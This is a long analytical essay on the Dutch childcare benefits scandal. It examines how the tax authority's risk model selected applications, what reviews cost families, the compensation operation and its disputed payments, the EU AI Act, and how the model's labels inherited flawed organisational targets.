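The journalist Jesse Frederik argued in *De Correspondent* in November 2020 that law and bureaucracy did most of the damage. The title of his account translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". Parents were losing a full year's benefit over unpaid contributions before the model existed, which supports his argument about the law. His claim that there were no perpetrators is harder to accept, because Toeslagen's managers were advised in 2017 to compensate parents and did not follow the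 advice.

The 2024 parliamentary inquiry spread the blame most widely. Its main conclusion was that the cabinet, parliament, the implementing agencies and the courts had all failed, according to DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025), a letter to parliament from two state secretaries. The inquiry committee also found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. But the committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the input, the model and the results of its runs were missing. The state secretaries strongly doubted that another attempt would find more.

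The Ministerie van Financiën has stressed that staff, not the model, always decided on benefits. This is true but a limited defence, because staff had to apply the strict rules to whatever applications the model sent them. The ministry acknowledged in December 2021 that people with the highest scores were more likely to face a large correction, which it blamed on the strict application of the law. In its April 2022 analysis, it added that more checks could mean more disproportionate harm, since a small mistake had large consequences.

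None of the four accounts says that the model created the harsh rules. Amnesty and the ministry agree that selection increased a parent's risk, but they disagree about whether the selection itself was wrong.

### What happened to the selected applications

In January 2024 the government published *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which counts how reviewers handled the model's selections from 2014 to 2019.

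| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 20,022 | 59,987 |
| Applications reviewed | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Benefit stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 24% | 29% |
| Benefit unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Benefit raised | 7% | 6% |
| Average yearly benefit before review | €9,971 | €2,099 |
| Average change | −€4,488 | −€896 |
| Median change | −€1,526 | −€205 |
| People also recognised as victims | 4,451 (22%) | 988 (1.6%) |

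The totals usually cited, about 80,000 people selected and 5,500 recognised victims, are the sums of the two columns, so they apparently count people twice if the model selected them for both benefits.

The average cut in childcare benefit was much larger than the median because some families lost very large amounts. In 4,742 childcare cases, or 18%, the cut was more than €10,000 a year.

A cut did not always create a debt, since new applicants had not yet received anything. Nor did a stop always mean that a parent lost the whole year's benefit. Reviewers stopped 10,181 childcare applications, but at most 7,222 of all the selected childcare cases ended with no benefit for that year. At least 2,959 stops, or 29%, were therefore followed by some final award. Some of these parents may have won an objection, and others may have been entitled to benefit for only part of the year.

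The number of correct cuts is also unknown. The Ministerie van Financiën gives the example of a tenant whose home does not qualify for rent benefit. Stopping that benefit is correct, regardless of how the application was selected. The same category includes parents who lost everything over one missing receipt.

### Why the overlap with recognised victims is hard to interpret

Among the selected childcare applicants, 4,451 were recognised victims, equal to about 17% of the commonly cited total of 26,000. A higher total would make the share smaller, but the count leaves out the model's first year and everyone recognised after the analysis. Even so, it suggests that most victims never had a childcare application selected by the model.

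The model's review did not necessarily harm these 4,451 people either. The compensation organisation UHT recognises parents as victims based on their whole history with childcare benefit, and the count included people it had recognised only provisionally, after a first light check. A group investigation could have ruined a parent in 2014, and the model could have selected the same parent in 2018 without causing any further damage.

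The file study of December 2024, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, offers a way to test this. If the model's reviews had created most of these victims, there should be far more of them among parents who lost their benefit than among parents who kept it. For each outcome, the researchers examined 100 childcare files that the model had selected:

| Outcome of the review | Recognised victims, model cases | Recognised victims, large-benefit cases |
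|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 35 | 45 |
| Lowered by at least 45% | 27 | 34 |
| Lowered by less than 45% | 26 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 26 | 22 |
| Raised | 32 | 24 |
| Total out of 500 | 146 | 145 |

Among the model cases, the outcome of the review made little difference. The gap between 35 and 26 could be due to chance in samples of this size, and a review that raised someone's benefit is unlikely to have ruined them. Many of these parents must have become victims through some other decision.

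Earlier harm may even have led the model to select some parents, since debts and previous refusals could raise their scores. If so, the overlap partly reflects existing victims being selected for another strict review.

For rent benefit, the overlap is almost useless as a measure of harm. Nearly three quarters of the model's selections concerned rent benefit, which the compensation scheme for childcare parents does not cover. The 988 recognised victims in the rent benefit column qualified because of their childcare benefit. Reviewers stopped the rent benefit of 24,730 people, and anyone wrongly refused would be among the recognised victims only if they had also been harmed over childcare benefit.

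### Did reviewers treat the model's selections more harshly?

The December study examined whether applicants selected by the model got harsher treatment than those selected in other ways. It compared 1,200 model cases with 1,200 others, half of them about childcare and half about rent.

For the childcare comparison, the researchers used applications from the check on large benefits, which selected those above €20,000 a year. For rent, they used people whom a reviewer had earlier marked for manual checks of any later change. Each set of 600 had 100 files for each of the five outcomes, plus 100 files of recognised victims, spread evenly over the years. Employees of Dienst Toeslagen who had never handled model cases then recorded each step, such as whether the reviewer had phoned the applicant or sent a reminder.

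A comparison of 2,400 files showed no sign that the model group was treated more harshly overall. Reviewers phoned the applicant or a third party, such as the nursery, in 140 of the 1,200 model group cases, compared with 83 of the 1,200 in the comparison group. Toeslagen added 28 of the model group to the fraud register within a year, compared with 34 of the comparison group. Reviewers passed only six files to a fraud team, three from each group.

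The main exception was the mark for "deviating treatment". When reviewers stopped a childcare benefit, they added this mark in 91 of 100 model cases but in only 51 of 100 large-benefit cases. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The researchers gave the difference little weight because the mark led to a new request for evidence in only seven of the 91 cases.

The study is reasonable evidence that reviewers followed much the same procedure however a childcare file reached them. This fits with the fact that they could not see the risk score. But the study's design limits what it can establish about harm.

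The most important limitation is that the researchers sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, so they could compare how reviewers had handled stopped applications but not how often reviewers stopped them. If, for example, reviewers had stopped 40% of the model's selections but only 20% of the large-benefit cases, the researchers would still have examined 100 stopped files from each group, and the sample would not have shown the difference.

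The comparison groups were also imperfect:

- The rent group proved unsuitable. Reviewers had requested information in only 12 of its 600 cases, compared with 423 of the model's, because they had often checked the same people shortly before.
- The childcare group was not entirely independent of the model. According to a January 2024 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, Toeslagen lacked the staff to review every large-benefit case from March 2019 and used the model's scores to help choose among them until that November. This affects only the last year of the comparison.
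- The researchers did not have figures on fines or the label of intent or gross negligence for the comparison groups. The study therefore could not compare one of the most damaging consequences.

The agency's own staff coded the files, supervised by two outside professors, a social psychologist and a statistician. The researchers chose not to judge whether the model should have selected someone or whether the correction was right, and they could not measure the effects on people's private lives. The professors supported the report but warned that reviewers might have been unnecessarily harsh to all the groups. In that case, equal treatment would mean only that the people the model selected were treated as badly as everyone else.

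### Whom the model exposed to the strict rules

A parent's risk of losing the benefit in a given year depended on two things:

*risk of losing the benefit = chance of a review × chance that the reviewer stops the benefit*

The December study concerned the review itself. The model made an applicant's chance of being reviewed differ about sixfold by nationality and twentyfold by whether the applicant had a partner.

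Some groups also submitted more applications and changes, but differences this large leave little doubt that the model helped determine who was reviewed.

The human rights institute also separated selection from treatment when it ruled on three parents' complaints in October 2023. It found that the criteria used to select these parents for checks were neutral and objectively justified, but that the harsh corrections and reclaims that followed were prohibited indirect discrimination on grounds of race. Weerts and colleagues explain that indirect discrimination in European law occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

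These rulings support the view that the treatment caused the harm, but they do not show that nothing was wrong with the model. They concern three individuals, while the data protection authority examined the nationality indicator itself and found it discriminatory. A selection method can also be unlawful even if the review that follows is fair.

### If the strict rules had existed without the model

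This situation actually existed before April 2013, so families would still have lost a full year's benefit over small amounts.

Most of the harm in the group investigations would also have occurred without the model, because Toeslagen usually selected those parents because of their childcare provider. Toeslagen used the model's scores in only a few investigations. In two of them, the scores were among its criteria for choosing a sample, and it investigated 130 people in total. It stopped at least one benefit for between 12 and 63 people in one of the two, but the number in the other is unclear.

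The harm from the monthly selection is harder to estimate. With no selection, the 10,181 childcare stops would not have happened in that form. But ministers wanted more checks and Toeslagen had a financial target, so the agency would almost certainly have selected applications in another way.

Toeslagen already had a simpler method, a points system now known as HR60, which it introduced in late 2012 when it had large backlogs of childcare cases awaiting a final decision. Staff wrote the rules and gave points to certain risk categories. The system settled low-scoring cases automatically and sent high-scoring ones to a reviewer. It did not learn from examples, but its rules later inspired some of the model's indicators.

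Rules written by people would not necessarily have been fairer. Staff also designed versions of HR60 for rent and health insurance benefits, with a rule based on whether the applicant had ever had an address abroad. Such a rule could have disadvantaged migrants without any machine learning. Toeslagen tried the rent version only in a pilot and never used the health insurance version, because the available information did not separate the cases well enough.

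Random selection would have spread the reviews more fairly and probably led to fewer stopped benefits, since the model was designed to flag applications that reviewers were likely to reject. The size of the difference is unknown because the government has not published the results of Toeslagen's random checks. Families selected at random would still have faced the same full repayment.

### If the model had worked with proportionate rules

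There is no comparable period in which Toeslagen used the model under proportionate rules, because it stopped the monthly selection so soon after the October 2019 rulings. An example can still show how the model and the rules interacted.

The low-income family in the earlier example, with €500 of its contribution unpaid, would lose €18,000 under the all-or-nothing rule and €450 under a proportionate one. Its yearly chance of review is roughly 4% or 0.6%, depending on nationality. The example assumes that reviewers find the shortfall in 39% of cases, the share of childcare applications they stopped. "Average loss" is the total loss divided by the number of such families, including those not reviewed.

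| | Chance of a loss each year | Average loss, all-or-nothing | Average loss, proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without Dutch nationality, with the model | 1 in 64 | €281 | €7 |
| Dutch parent, with the model | 1 in 430 | €42 | €1 |
| Any parent, same number of reviews at random | 1 in 370 | €49 | €1 |

In this example, changing the rule divides every loss by 40. Replacing the model with random selection cuts the risk for parents without Dutch nationality to about a sixth, but slightly raises it for Dutch parents. The rule therefore accounts for most of the financial damage to an affected family, and the model for much of the difference in risk between the groups.

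The factor of 40 applies only to families like this one. A parent who had used no childcare would lose the whole benefit under either rule. Nobody reassessed the selected applications, so it is unknown how many stops a proportionate rule would have prevented.

A proportionate rule would also have done little for parents who never managed to send their documents. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where Toeslagen stopped childcare benefit, it had requested information but sent no reminder before doing so. To protect these parents, it would have had to change its procedure as well as its reading of the law.

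Even if every reviewer had eventually reached the right decision, the selection itself would still have caused some harm. If a review took three months, a new applicant entitled to €18,000 a year would have had to find €4,500 for the nursery. Parents without Dutch nationality would have faced such delays about six times as often as Dutch parents.

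## Compensation and the new rules for risk selection

Once the scandal was public, the state had to compensate the parents, and Toeslagen had to find another way to choose which applications to check. The government set up UHT in 2020 to handle the compensation. Like Toeslagen, UHT had to judge from incomplete files whether parents were telling the truth, but this time the government wanted the parents to be believed.

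### The €30,000 payment and the full assessment

Parents could apply to UHT until the end of 2023, and almost 70,000 did. UHT first does a quick check and pays €30,000 to each parent who passes, even if Toeslagen wrongly reclaimed much less. It then does a full assessment, in which it goes through the parent's history with childcare benefit, listens to their story and pays more if it calculates their compensation at more than €30,000.

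A parent can qualify for compensation if Toeslagen was biased against them, applied the rules too harshly, or wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. UHT assesses individual cases for bias using five criteria, which the Ministerie van Financiën listed in July 2026. They closely follow the questions UHT had used to compare group investigations with CAF 11, such as whether Toeslagen had stopped the benefit without assessing the parent individually.

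By the end of 2025 UHT had recognised 43,753 victims, far more than the commonly cited 26,000. The figure comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), in which state secretary Sandra Palmen answers MPs' questions. UHT recognised 14,805 of these parents, about a third, only in the full assessment, after the quick check had missed them, and another 92 only after they objected.

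About 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000. The average for all recognised parents was €40,400, so the others must have received around €56,000 on average. Nearly 1,900 parents got more than €90,000.

These payments came to just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of the €6.9 billion the whole operation had cost by the end of 2025. The government has made €11.6 billion available. The operation also pays off private debts, an average of €13,921 each for 15,502 parents. In January 2025 it employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff. Municipalities help families with matters such as housing and work, and a bill of October 2026 would keep that help available until at least 2030, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

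### Claims for further damage

A parent who lost a house or a business may have lost far more than €30,000. Parents can claim this further damage after the full assessment. A committee used to calculate each parent's actual losses, but at its pace, clearing the queue would have taken another ten to twenty years. The committee stopped accepting new cases in February 2026.

Most parents now receive fixed amounts for each type of loss. They can tell their story to Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, or enter their losses on the website MijnHerstel, which opened in December 2025. Hart van Nederland reported in September that four in five choose SGH, although an offer takes about three months there and can take less than a month on the website. SGH's settlements since the summer of 2024 have averaged more than €76,000.

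Parents whose losses do not fit the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show that the reclaim caused each loss and how large the loss was. They also give up the fixed offer, so a parent who turns down €80,000 in the hope of €120,000 could end up with €50,000.

In March 2026 the Ministry of Finance wrote that parents on the fixed-amount routes need no "proof" and only have to make it plausible that something happened, sometimes with supporting documents. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, however, reports that its method costs more than expected, partly because the ministry wants to see so many documents.

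By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for further damage, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to do so eventually. Only 3,300 had completed a claim by March. To make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, SGH would have to handle at least 675 cases a month, but in September it was handling about 300. Palmen set up a taskforce to speed up the process. In October members of parliament still saw no concrete action, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

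UHT is also slow to decide on objections. It has 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension, but its advisory committee alone takes 21 weeks on average. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered UHT 17,937 times to decide by a set deadline, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen acknowledged that the system for compensating further damage had not complied with the law.

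The cost of compensation may still grow if more children claim for their own damage after the November ruling. Van Dijk and colleagues questioned the government about that ruling.

### NRC's finding of June 2026

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. That would be almost half of the about 44,000 parents who had received compensation. *NRC* had spoken to seven people closely involved and seen internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

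At €30,000 each, the payments to these parents come to at least €600 million, about a third of the €1.7 billion. The share would be almost half only if these parents received as much on average as everyone else.

The disputed group consists of parents whose benefit Toeslagen had stopped, supposedly without writing to them first. The government counted this as bias because a parent who gets no letter has no chance to respond. *NRC*'s sources said that many of these parents had received letters, and that officials had warned about this from the beginning.

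Toeslagen had a record of the letters. According to the sources, successive state secretaries knew of it but did not let UHT's assessors use it. Without examining the record, they assumed it was incomplete or irrelevant, or thought that using it did not suit an operation meant to make up for earlier mistrust. The sources believed that politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

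The government's auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, had investigated the record before *NRC* published its article. NL Times reports that they confirmed the record existed and found no reason to doubt its accuracy. They drew no conclusions about individual parents in their report, which parliament received in February 2026.

### The ministry's reply

The Ministerie van Financiën had given its own account in March. When it designed the scheme in 2020, it looked at the CAF cases, which staff had handled manually, with no central record of letters. Officials assumed the records were just as poor for the bulk process, in which computers produced many of the letters.

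The ministry admits that there were warnings. Before 2024, staff told their superiors that the policy was very generous and that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing. One warning mentioned information about letters sent in a certain period. Each time, officials confirmed the policy or changed it only slightly. In the summer of 2024, they received a specific report about a record of requests, reminders and replies that Toeslagen was still using in its daily work. The ministry then asked the auditors to examine it.

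The two accounts agree that staff warned about the errors. But *NRC*'s sources say the state secretaries knew about the record and blocked its use, while the ministry says it had no concrete evidence of a reliable record until 2024.

When *NRC* asked for a response, the ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said only that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. In July Palmen called the newspaper's account "incorrect and incomplete". She argued that the record shows that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. A parent may also have been a victim for another reason, because UHT did not look for other signs of bias once it had recognised someone because of a missing letter.

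This is a good objection to the figure of 20,000, which may include parents who would have qualified anyway, but a weaker one to the claim that many payments were mistaken. Palmen said that only repeating the full assessments could show how many parents were recognised because of missing letters, and she refused to do this because it would upset parents and delay the operation. But a random sample of 400 recognised parents would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points, and the government could promise those parents beforehand that they would keep their money.

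The government has no plans to reclaim wrongly paid compensation or to find out the total amount, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The law makes an exception for people who deliberately gave false information, or who knew or should have known they were not entitled to compensation.

### What a missing letter could prove

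UHT needed a copy of the letter before it could conclude that Toeslagen had been right to cut a parent's benefit for not responding to it. Its assessors could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards. If a parent said that no letter had come in 2014, the lack of a copy didn't show whether Toeslagen had sent one, so UHT decided the case on the parent's word.

Parents had good reasons to distrust the files. Toeslagen could fail to register a reply if the parent had not used the enclosed form, and it did not always process documents that parents handed in at an office. *NRC*'s finding is also more plausible for the bulk process than for manual reviews, where Toeslagen often skipped the reminder it should have sent.

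### Errors in the parents' favour

The policy of believing parents had broad support in parliament. The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) sets out the aims of the recovery operation, which are to recognise the injustice, compensate for mistakes and damage, and help families move on. These aims do not include finding out whether the money goes to people who were harmed.

Nobody outside the government is likely to report this kind of error. A parent whom UHT wrongly rejects can object, hire a lawyer or go to court, but a parent whom it wrongly recognises has no reason to complain. UHT counted 24 objections since September 2025 in which it had departed from its advisory committee's opinion to the parent's disadvantage, but it does not count departures in the parent's favour. Parents' ratings of the full assessment, which average 7.1 out of 10, cannot show whether UHT has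 overpaid anyone.

"Never distrust parents again" therefore became a target with no measure of errors, much like the fraud target before it. Toeslagen had counted the payments it stopped without subtracting those it stopped wrongly, and UHT counts the parents it recognises as victims without knowing how many were not. In both cases staff warned their superiors, who kept the policy.

But the two errors do very different damage. An undeserved €30,000 costs the taxpayer money, while an undeserved debt of €18,000 could ruin a family. If UHT rejects a real victim, the state wrongs the same person twice. This is the main argument for accepting some mistaken payments, and it can be made more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a parent is a real victim and *H* the harm, in euros, of rejecting a real victim. Believing the parent is the better choice if

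*p × H > (1 − p) × €30,000*

*H* only has to exceed €30,000 if half of the parents in doubtful cases are real victims, but €270,000 if one in ten is. A generous policy is therefore easy to defend when the evidence is unclear. Keeping the letter record from the assessors is much harder to defend, because the record could have helped them estimate *p*.

The mistaken payments also hurt real victims because the extra cases delayed their help, according to Hart van Nederland. Parents whom UHT wrongly recognised as victims can also claim compensation for further damage, which puts them in the same queue.

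The ministry has started to limit the consequences without reopening old decisions. It now uses the letter record in objections and court cases. It has also tightened the rules on further damage. It no longer automatically assumes that a reclaim caused a parent's later problems if the parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or if Toeslagen quickly reversed the reclaim. It still assumes this if Toeslagen stopped the benefit while the child was in care, if the parent waited at least a year for a correction, or if the family lived at or below subsistence level.

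### Repairs to the selection and review of applications

Toeslagen has changed how it selects and reviews applications in several ways, and the courts and the wider government have made other changes. Each change addresses a different fault.

| Fault | Repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model used nationality and learned from earlier suspicions | Toeslagen shut it down in July 2020 and will use it only for research | Toeslagen still considers risk selection necessary |
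| A small mistake could cost a year's benefit | Proportionate reclaims since October 2019 | The requirement to work is still all-or-nothing |
| Some letters reminded parents and stopped their benefit at the same time | Toeslagen no longer sends them | Staff still have to send a proper reminder |
| A mark in the file sent every later change to a reviewer | Toeslagen deleted marks more than a year old and tightened the criteria | Reviewers can still add new marks |
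| Toeslagen did not properly examine the model's purpose and effects | A safeguards framework and human rights assessments | Managers have to act on the results |
| Parents did not know that a model had selected them | A public register of government algorithms | It describes systems, not individual selections |

Proportionate reclaims help families most because they limit the damage no matter how Toeslagen chooses which applications to check. The other changes mainly affect who gets checked and how.

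The safeguards framework sets conditions for every selection tool that Toeslagen uses. A human rights assessment requires an organisation to explain what an algorithm is for, which data it uses, what happens to the people it selects and which of their rights this affects. Toeslagen now also accepts that what staff do with a model's output matters at least as much as the model itself, according to the description of the department's new policy on algorithms in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*.

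That policy still relies on staff to review every selected application. Manual review is a sensible minimum, but staff also reviewed every application the old model selected, and this did not protect parents from the harsh rules.

The table also can't reveal errors among people whom a model never selects. To find those errors, Toeslagen needs the random samples that the ministry recommended in 2022. A second reviewer would also have to check some of the decisions, or the samples would repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

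### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that does only preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people. The old model scored applicants on their income, debts and household, so a similar model would probably count as high-risk even if staff made the final decision.

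The developer of a high-risk system must use suitable and sufficiently representative data, examine it for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. A public authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties address several of the old model's faults. For example, Toeslagen had no records of how it trained the model before 2016.

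The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest. The original text sets a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using.

The Act would not have prevented the worst of the scandal. It regulates AI systems, not rules such as the all-or-nothing rule.

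### Pilots of a new rent benefit model

Toeslagen has been testing possible successors to the old model for years. A "treatment choice model" was still in its pilot phase in February 2022. By December 2024, Toeslagen was running the second pilot of *Indicatie Gericht Behandelen* (roughly "handling based on indications"), a model for rent benefit.

The second pilot was meant to test how well the model worked, provide data for the privacy and human rights assessments, and identify what Toeslagen should change before using the model regularly. The government promised to inform parliament before regular use began. Toeslagen had finished the privacy assessment of the old model only after it stopped using that model.

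If Toeslagen judges the model by how often reviewers correct the applications it selects, it will again reward the model for wrong corrections as well as right ones. Better measures would be the number of tenants who avoided a debt and the number of corrections upheld by a second review.

On 4 December 2026 the government sent parliament an evaluation of the benefits law and of Toeslagen's work and services from 2021 to 2025. The government's response appears in 1848.nl's *Beleidsreactie periodieke rapportage Toeslagen* (2026). An earlier evaluation covered 2016 to 2020, so this is the first in the series to cover only years after the old model was shut down.

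### A model for offering help with debts

Toeslagen also has a model that predicts which parents will get into trouble with childcare benefit debts, so that it can offer them help. Development began in 2018, while the old risk model was still in use. Toeslagen introduced the new model in mid-2020, paused it soon afterwards because of the privacy problems with the old one, and restarted it in February 2021.

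Parliament did not hear about it until a year later. In November 2021 a member of the lower house asked whether Toeslagen was using any self-learning models, and the government's answer left this one out. The Ministerie van Financiën corrected the omission in February 2022. It said it knew of no other comparable models at Toeslagen but could not rule them out, and it started an inventory.

The model covers parents who receive childcare benefit and have a large childcare benefit debt, but who do not yet face forced collection, such as wage seizure. Every month it ranks them by the chance that they will face forced collection in half a year. The parents ranked highest are offered personal guidance. They can refuse it or stop at any time, and they do not face extra checks. If their current benefit looks wrong, a staff member discusses with them whether to change it.

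| | Old risk model | Debt-prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Whether an application is incorrect | Whether a parent will face forced collection in half a year |
| Examples it learns from | Mostly applications that staff had chosen to review | Everyone in the target group at several past dates |
| What happens to people with high scores | A strict review, sometimes without payments | An offer of help |

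The debt model uses much of the same data as the old model. Its eight indicators include the number of children, the parent's debts to Toeslagen and the parent's own contribution to the childcare bill, all of which the old model also used. At first, analysts trained the new model partly on data they had prepared for the old one, but without its labels, its weights or nationality. A parent with debts and a low contribution, who was more likely to face a strict review under the old model, is more likely to get an offer of help under the new one.

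The privacy assessment *Voorspellend model problematische schulden Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) identifies the problem with training a model mostly on people whom staff had already selected as high-risk. To avoid it, the analysts took the entire target group at various past dates and looked up who faced forced collection six months later. They could therefore also see what happened to low-scoring parents, who rarely appeared in the old model's training examples.

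The assessment concludes that this minimises the chance of bias. That is too optimistic, because forced collection is itself a decision by the tax authority. Some debts in the examples probably came from the all-or-nothing rule, and parents wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable repayment plan. The model may partly have learned to recognise people whom the state had treated harshly. That matters less when the result is an offer of help, but it would matter a great deal if Toeslagen used the scores for checks. The list of names did go to the department's enforcement branch, in a spreadsheet sent by email, although the assessment required a password and forbade recipients to pass the list on or use it for anything else.

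When the analysts removed two indicators to protect privacy, unpaid health insurance premiums and tax debts, the predictions became less accurate. Parents who refuse the guidance still cannot opt out of having their data used to train the model.

Neither the ministry's letter nor the privacy assessment reports how many parents accepted help, or whether fewer of them ended up in forced collection. Accurate predictions would not prove that the guidance works, because a phone call may not help the families a model correctly identifies as being in trouble. If Toeslagen has more high-scoring parents than it can help, it could test the guidance by offering it to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' debts six months later.

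The same comparison would also guard against an error that arises when guidance works. Toeslagen retrains the model once a year. If guidance keeps parents out of forced collection, they appear in the new training data as people who had no problem, and the retrained model may give similar parents a lower score. Analysts would have to record who had received help, or the model could gradually stop selecting the families that guidance helps most.

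## What the case shows about objectives inherited from organisations

Toeslagen's analysts trained the risk model on decisions that reviewers had already made under the all-or-nothing rule, so nobody first had to write down what a good decision was. The model therefore inherited the department's standard of a correct application, including its faults.

### The goal, the target and the label

For one application, let *e* be the benefit the parent should receive and *a* the benefit Toeslagen finally awards. Here *e* follows the proportionate reading of the law that the Council of State adopted in October 2019. The loss from a decision is

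*a − e* if the award is too high, and *h(e − a)* if it is too low.

The function *h* turns a shortfall in euros into harm. It rises faster than the shortfall, because most families can absorb a loss of €200 but not one of €18,000. A reasonable version of the intended goal is to keep the sum of these losses across all families low. Fraud is one cause of awards that are too high.

The financial target measured something else. For a claim *c* that Toeslagen had not yet paid, the yield of a review was roughly

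*yield = s × (c − a)* if the reviewer lowered the benefit, and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is the share that Toeslagen thought it could not have recovered later. Neither *e* nor *h* appears in this formula. The model's label contained even less information: "correct" or "incorrect", without an amount.

Suppose three parents each claim €18,000, and Toeslagen holds the money back until the year is over. With the planners' assumption that *s* is 50%, the reviews end like this:

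| Parent | Should receive | Receives under the all-or-nothing rule | Recorded yield | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged the invoices and used no childcare | €0 | €0 | €9,000 | Incorrect |
| Left €500 of the bill unpaid | €17,550 | €0 | €9,000 | Incorrect |
| Sent a contract that staff failed to scan | €18,000 | €0 | €9,000 | Incorrect |

The first decision is right and the other two could ruin a family, but the yield and the label are the same for all three. Some information about the goal was lost each time Toeslagen turned it into something that staff or a computer could use:

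| Step | What counted | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Financial target | Unpaid benefit that staff stopped or lowered | Whether the decision was right |
| All-or-nothing rule | Any failed condition | How small the failure was |
| Label | Correct or incorrect | The amount, and whether the parent meant to deceive |
| Score | Resemblance to past corrections | Mistakes among people whom staff rarely checked |
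| Use of scores in fraud investigations | A high number | That the number measured mistakes, not fraud |

The target gave Toeslagen a reason to do more checks but did not train the model, so these steps did not form a single chain. The rule determined both how much a parent could lose in each check and what the model learned from it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss in social media. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper argues that an AI system can follow its organisation's intentions perfectly and still do harm if those intentions conflict with what other people value.

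Their remedy is a richer way of representing values, so that a system can tell a lasting value from a passing impulse. This probably would not have helped at Toeslagen, because ministers had already stated the missing values in their 2013 letter to parliament, and neither the target nor the labels reflected them.

### If the model had predicted perfectly

From 2014 to 2019, the model selected 26,054 childcare applications for review, and reviewers changed the benefit in about 70% of them. A model that predicted reviewers' decisions perfectly would have selected only applications that they were going to change. With the same number of reviews and the same mix of changes, stopped benefits would have risen from 10,181 to about 14,500. Some of these stops would have been justified, but wrongful stops would also have risen by 43%.

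Toeslagen might instead have used the better model to do fewer reviews, since it sometimes adjusted the number of checks to reach its yield. It could have made the same changes with about 18,200 reviews, avoiding some 7,800 in which staff found nothing to change and sparing many parents a wait for their money. But just as many parents would have lost their benefit.

A model with perfect predictions would have flagged a different set of parents. It would have identified mistakes in groups that staff rarely checked, so the training loop would no longer have directed reviewers back to the same people.

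Accurately finding mistakes in applications would have been useful under a proportionate rule. It does harm only if the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake. The Ministerie van Financiën found rents divisible by ten, a possible sign of guessing, in 42% of the selected rent benefit applications but among only 6% of all recipients. If a tenant guessed €600 and the rent in the contract is €587.40, an early correction prevents a small debt.

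The test concerns a model that predicts reviewers' decisions. A model that perfectly predicted forgery would have spared the parent with the small unpaid bill and the parent whose contract went missing. Toeslagen could not have trained such a model on its labels, because the labels did not record intent.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person and then base a decision on the prediction. It argues that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. But it overstates the model's part in the Dutch case by stating that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. The algorithm selected about 20,000 people for childcare reviews between 2014 and 2019, which did not amount to accusing them of fraud.

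A better question than who will be corrected is who will be better off after a check. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of two students at risk of dropping out. One is struggling academically and would benefit from counselling, while the other plans to leave to start a company. A college that wants to help should predict the effect of counselling, not just the risk of dropping out. For Toeslagen, the equivalent would have been

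*value of a review = loss without the review − loss with the review*

Reviewing the parent with €500 unpaid would save the state a €450 overpayment but wrongly take €17,550 from the family. The value of the review is far below zero, so a model built on this formula would not have selected the family for review, even under the all-or-nothing rule. But to build that model, Toeslagen would have needed to estimate what each parent should have received and how much harm a refusal would do. Officials with those estimates would have had good reason to change the rule itself.

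### Fairness constraints, human review and explanations

A fairness constraint makes a model meet a statistical condition, such as selecting two groups at the same rate. The model led Toeslagen to review about 5,000 childcare applications from people without Dutch nationality. If the model had selected these applicants in proportion to their 4% share of recipients, Toeslagen would have reviewed about 1,000 of their applications and about 4,000 more from Dutch parents. This would have removed a serious inequality, but reviewers would still have reviewed the same number of applications and applied the same rule.

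Narayanan argues that we can learn little from a model's statistical properties about what happens to people, and attributes the Dutch scandal to a lack of procedural protections. He lists it among cases in which automated systems accused people of welfare fraud, often with no chance to appeal. Dutch parents could appeal, but a right to appeal protects people only if judges are willing to question the rule, and for years the highest court upheld the rule under which the parents had lost their benefit.

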